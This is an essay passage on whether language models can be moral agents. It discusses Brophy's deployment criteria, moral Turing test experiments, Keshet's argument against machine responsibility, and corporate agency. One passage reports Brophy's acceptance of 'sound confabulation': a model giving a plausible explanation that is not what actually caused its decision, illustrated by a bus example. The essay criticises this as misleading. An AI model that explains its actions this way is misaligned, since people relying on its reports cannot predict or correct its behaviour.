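An organisation that wants to use a language model for morally important work needs a more demanding test. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older criteria for moral machines assumed programs whose reasoning people could inspect, and proposes ten criteria for models that are largely opaque:

| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act within the range of what people could defend |
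| Context sensitivity | Adjust to morally relevant details |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a stated set of values and resist biases in its data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack or stress |
| Trustworthiness | Justify people's reliance by its record on the other criteria |
| Corrigibility | Change reliably when people correct it |
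| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Handle complex tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new dilemmas and criticise bad norms |

Brophy calls this a functionalist approach, but the ten criteria mostly concern what a system does, not the roles of its inner states. A system that met all of them would behave similarly to a moral agent but might not be functionally equivalent to one. Brophy doesn't claim otherwise. He assumes language models are not moral agents and asks when deploying them would be acceptable.

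Brophy's criterion of partial transparency requires little of a machine's internal workings. He accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it doesn't describe what caused it. Suppose a driverless bus waits for a man running towards the stop, and its language model generates the explanation that the next bus is an hour away, but the bus actually waited because its software mistook him for an obstacle. The explanation gives a good reason to wait, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict whether the bus would wait for the next latecomer.

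Brophy points out that people also invent reasons after the fact, and cites psychologists who think much human moral reasoning works this way. But we trust a person's judgment less when we learn her reasons don't affect what she does. A friend can also sometimes show her she is rationalising, and she may then decide differently.

He expects critics to call simulated ethics "moral fakery", like an actor's performance of virtue. He accepts the comparison, as long as the actor always does what a virtuous person would do. That standard may be reasonable for a bus company, whose passengers mainly need the bus to behave well, but it leaves open whether the bus has judged anything.

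Brophy uses Huckleberry Finn to explain moral imagination. A model trained on texts from the slave-owning South might condemn Huck for helping Jim, whereas an ideal model would approve of his help and criticise the norms of its time. Huck would fail this criterion, because he never rejected those norms. If Arpaly is right that he deserves credit, a list of such criteria could exclude a morally admirable agent as well as admit a skilful actor.

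### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell it from a human in written conversation. Fifty years later, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the idea to morality. In their moral Turing test, interrogators discuss moral questions with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if they cannot reliably tell which is which. A machine might be identifiable because it behaves better than a person, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a version in which people compare the two and judge which is less moral.

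In 2024 Aharoni and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind with GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated written moral evaluations by people and by the model, without knowing the source. They rated the model's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they were then asked which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparison of quality but failed the original test, possibly because participants recognised its answers by their higher quality. In 2025 Dillon and colleagues obtained a similar result for quality when they compared a later model's advice with a newspaper ethics columnist's.

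These experiments show that people find a model's moral writing persuasive. Because the raters see only the text, the experiments can't distinguish a model that judges well from one that imitates judges well. Stahl uses the moral Turing test to argue that computers do not capture the meaning of the information they process.

### How people decide that a machine is moral

People's impressions can also come from facts that have little to do with morality. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with about 3,900 people to test whether describing an AI as more intelligent makes it seem more moral. In one study, British adults read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some were told that the character had very low intelligence, and they rated its morality. They then read that a breakthrough had greatly increased the character's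 intelligence (a pill for Tom, an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI) and rated its morality again. The ratings rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI.

Intelligence might plausibly help someone to understand morality, so a later study with 362 people separated moral competence from moral motivation. The questions about competence asked how well Tom or OmegaAI knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an act was right or wrong. Those about motivation asked about concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Myers and Everett also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. The increase in intelligence had these estimated effects:

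| Change in average rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The change in Tom's trustworthiness was small enough to be due to chance, and Myers and Everett consider the evidence weak that OmegaAI seemed less dangerous. OmegaAI may also have gained more trust because people initially trusted it much less than Tom. But the rise in perceived moral motivation is striking, since participants had learned nothing about what either of them wanted.

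People disagree about whether it is a mistake to infer good motives from intelligence. Writers on AI safety have defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, jokes about how good a chess computer would have to become before it began to feed the hungry. Socrates, however, thought that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some philosophers hold that anyone who recognises a moral reason must be motivated by it. Myers and Everett report that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who infer good motives from intelligence may therefore be roughly right about present systems but mistaken about the reason.

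#### The same evidence as for other people

A behaviourist can reply that nobody directly observes another person's motives either. We judge a colleague's honesty from what she says and does. If that evidence is good enough to judge her by, rejecting it for a machine looks like prejudice. Floridi describes two agents in a hospital, a human being and a program, that monitor patients, make decisions and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. One kills a patient and the other cures one. He argues that if an observer can't tell which is which, both must count as moral agents.

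Someone observing a colleague and a language model has similar evidence about how both behave, but we usually know more about the colleague than an observer could see. She has a brain like ours and was taught morality by the people around her as she grew up, much as we were, and we know from our own case what often lies behind such behaviour. A language model may have been trained on good answers to the questions we ask it, so imitation is a much more plausible alternative explanation for its answers than for hers.

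The philosopher Ned Block gave a different argument, which would apply even to a machine that behaved perfectly. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and responds by looking up the right one. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the idea is coherent. In a moral Turing test within that length, the machine would do as well as a wise person without ever weighing one consideration against another.

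If Block is right, producing the right outputs is not enough for moral judgment. But his machine is not a counterexample to functionalism, because it has no states that play the roles of beliefs, desires and judgments. Functional equivalence could therefore still be enough.

### Whether a language model can choose

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems of the kind behind today's chatbots cannot be morally responsible, whatever they write. The argument applies to transformers, the type of neural network that most language models use:

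1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

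"Intentionality" is the philosophical term for being about something. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because its makers and users give it that meaning. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

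Taking an action as one's own means being able to answer for it, defend it or disown it. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend can do this, but someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure cannot be blamed in the same way, because the movement expressed no commitment.

#### The random step and what comes before it

Suppose a language model is asked whether to share or keep some money, and gives "share" a probability of 70 per cent and "keep" 30 per cent. If the program picks at random according to those probabilities, it will recommend keeping the money in about three runs out of ten. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make an act anyone's own.

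He is right about the random step, but a defender of machine agency would look for deliberation before it. A doctor who can't decide between two equally good drugs might toss a coin, but she has already deliberated in ruling out the other drugs. Likewise, what matters about the model is how it arrived at 70 and 30.

Keshet says it does so by statistical association. Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for understanding it or getting the facts right. In a model trained only on text, words connect only with other words. Some models also process images and sound, but he cites evidence that they still rely too heavily on text. Models that write out their reasoning choose among possible answers by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone else has designed, and he denies that this amounts to recognising reasons as reasons.

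These points make scepticism about present models reasonable, but they don't show that the design rules out agency. A neuroscientist who knew enough about a woman's brain might give a probability for each word she could say next, and she would still mean what she said. Natural selection rewards reproduction, not truth, yet it produced creatures with beliefs. Keshet also writes that developers don't use sampling in training, which is true of learning to predict text but not of the later reinforcement learning, where an algorithm scores answers the model has generated. To show that a network only associates words, one would have to examine what it has learned as well as how it learned.

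Keshet's evidence about commitment is stronger. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. A person who did this would owe her listeners an explanation, and might say that the broken promise was made under threat or admit that she had been wrong. If a model treats neither statement as binding, it is hard to say that it is committed to either. But engineers could give a model a lasting memory and train it to resolve such conflicts, so this objection may not apply to later systems.

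#### Borrowed meaning and the functionalist's reply

Keshet considers the objection that a system has beliefs and desires if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. This is Dennett's view. Keshet answers that predicting a system this way, however useful, doesn't show that anything has meaning for it. His answer depends on a contrast between human intentionality and the derived intentionality of machines, which Dennett rejects. Dennett has argued that human intentionality is also derived, since natural selection shaped our brains for its own "purposes" much as engineers shape machines for theirs. Keshet needs to show that people have more than derived intentionality, but his examples of the woman and the thermometer assume it.

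Even so, Dennett's view doesn't make language models responsible, since he applied it to Deep Blue and still thought that moral responsibility required more.

Keshet responds to functionalism by arguing that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree that matching outputs isn't enough. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning and authorship, but functionalists think the right organisation would provide both.

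Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to hospital on Thursday. She turns down other plans for that day and sets off even if something more enjoyable comes up. If her car breaks down, she apologises and looks for a taxi. She can also say what would release her from the promise. A functionalist can say that to have a commitment is to be in a state with causes and effects like these. If a machine had such a state, Keshet would have to explain what was missing.

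Keshet would say that the commitment must be meaningful for the machine itself. If that means the machine must feel something, the question becomes the one Véliz and Semler dispute. If it means the commitment must guide the machine without anyone having to interpret it, a machine could meet the condition. He leaves open whether intrinsic intentionality has a purely physical basis, so his argument doesn't exclude every possible machine.

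### Who answers for the harm

If a machine can't be responsible, someone else may have to answer for what it does. Keshet names designers, deployers, users and institutions, and Brophy also thinks blame is probably shared by several parties. This view is easy to apply when a bank knowingly uses a biased classifier. It is harder to apply if the classifier retrains itself every night and gradually begins to refuse good borrowers from one district. The engineers may say it worked when they delivered it, and the managers may say they relied on the engineers.

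Floridi compares designers to the parents of an adult criminal. Others might blame the parents for how they raised him, but they won't go to prison for his crimes. The comparison fails because a classifier, unlike an adult, can't answer for its actions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for its behaviour. But a program's unpredictability can also increase what its designer, or a bank that uses it, owes people. A bank that lets a classifier change its own rules has a stronger duty to keep checking the classifier's decisions, and the bank can be to blame for neglecting that duty even if nobody foresaw the particular error.

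Reasonable precautions may not prevent all harm. The law can still make the bank compensate the borrowers, as it sometimes makes people pay for damage that was not their fault. Stahl describes a pragmatic argument for ascribing responsibility to computers, which is that we cannot reduce what they do to human actions. However, a computer that owns nothing can't compensate anyone, and holding it responsible would give the people who profit from it an excuse.

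#### Companies as agents

Many philosophers think a company can be a responsible agent even though it has no experiences of its own. If they are right, an agent might be responsible without being conscious.

A company's decisions are not always a simple sum of its members' opinions, as Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued. Suppose a bank lends only if an applicant can afford the loan and has filled in the form honestly. Three members of its credit committee disagree:

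| | Can she afford it? | Is the form honest? | Should the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions and follows its policy, the bank lends, although two of the committee's three members think it shouldn't. The decision follows from judgments the committee reached as a body, so it makes sense to ask the bank for its reasons as well as each member for theirs.

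Pettit argues that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about the options and can control what it does in light of that judgment. He does not list feeling among these conditions. A bank can also have lasting commitments. If it has promised a borrower a fixed rate, it still owes her that rate after every employee who agreed to it has left. Its records, procedures and contracts carry the commitment forward, but most conversations with a language model have no lasting effect of this kind.

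But everyone on the committee is conscious. They know what it is like to be refused something they need, and they can be ashamed of the bank's conduct. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires feeling can say that the company's responsibility depends on its members' feelings, as the meaning of a thermometer reading depends on the people who use it. The comparison with companies therefore shows that a responsible agent need not have a single mind of its own, but not that an agent with no conscious members, such as a bank run entirely by programs, could be responsible.

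### Two different conclusions

It is one thing to conclude that present machines fall short because they match people only in some of their behaviour. It is a much stronger claim that no functional organisation could ever be enough for moral judgment. Most of the evidence bears only on the weaker conclusion:

| Argument | Do present systems fall short? | Is every functional organisation insufficient? |
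|---|---|---|
| Models may imitate moral reasoning they have read | Good reason to doubt their answers | No support |
| Models contradict themselves and lack lasting commitments | Supports this for models that do | No support |
| Agents with fixed objectives can't question them | Supports this for such agents | No support |
| People infer good motives from intelligence | Shows only that impressions are weak evidence | No support |
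| Block's machine gives perfect answers by looking them up | Shows that good answers alone are not enough | No support |
| Following rules for symbols never produces understanding | Yes, if true | Yes for any program, if true |
| Moral agency requires feeling | Yes, if present systems feel nothing | Only if the right organisation could exist without feeling |

Keshet relies on John Searle for the claim about symbols. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and returns answers that a Chinese speaker would find excellent. The questions could be about debts and broken promises, and he would still have no idea what he was saying. Searle concluded that no program can produce understanding merely by manipulating symbols, because the man has everything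 a program has.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he would still understand nothing. His critics say that the man's head might then contain a second system of beliefs that he is unaware of. That sounds strange, but intuitions about a rulebook complicated enough to handle any conversation are not very reliable. The example gives some reason to doubt that a program is enough for understanding, but it does not prove that a program isn't enough.

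To show that functional equivalence is not enough, the argument from feeling also needs the premise that a machine could have a person's whole functional organisation without the feeling. Véliz and Himma hold that moral agency requires consciousness. Many functionalists hold that consciousness itself depends on functional organisation, so a machine organised like a person in every relevant way would feel what a person feels. If these functionalists are right, functional equivalence would be enough even if moral agency requires consciousness. Philosophers who believe zombies are possible have tried to show that the organisation could exist without the feeling.

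Functionalists have their own difficulty in deciding how closely a machine must match a person. Volkov's simulated anger has a trigger and a few effects, and hardly anyone would count it as real anger. Requiring a copy of every cell in a human brain is plausibly too strict for moral judgment, since it would exclude intelligent extraterrestrials with different brains. The woman who promised her friend a lift might blush if she forgot. A machine might never blush, but still remember its promises, put them ahead of easier tasks and make amends when it failed. It would differ from her in one role and match her in several others. A functionalist needs a reason to count some of these roles as essential to owing someone a lift and others as merely human.
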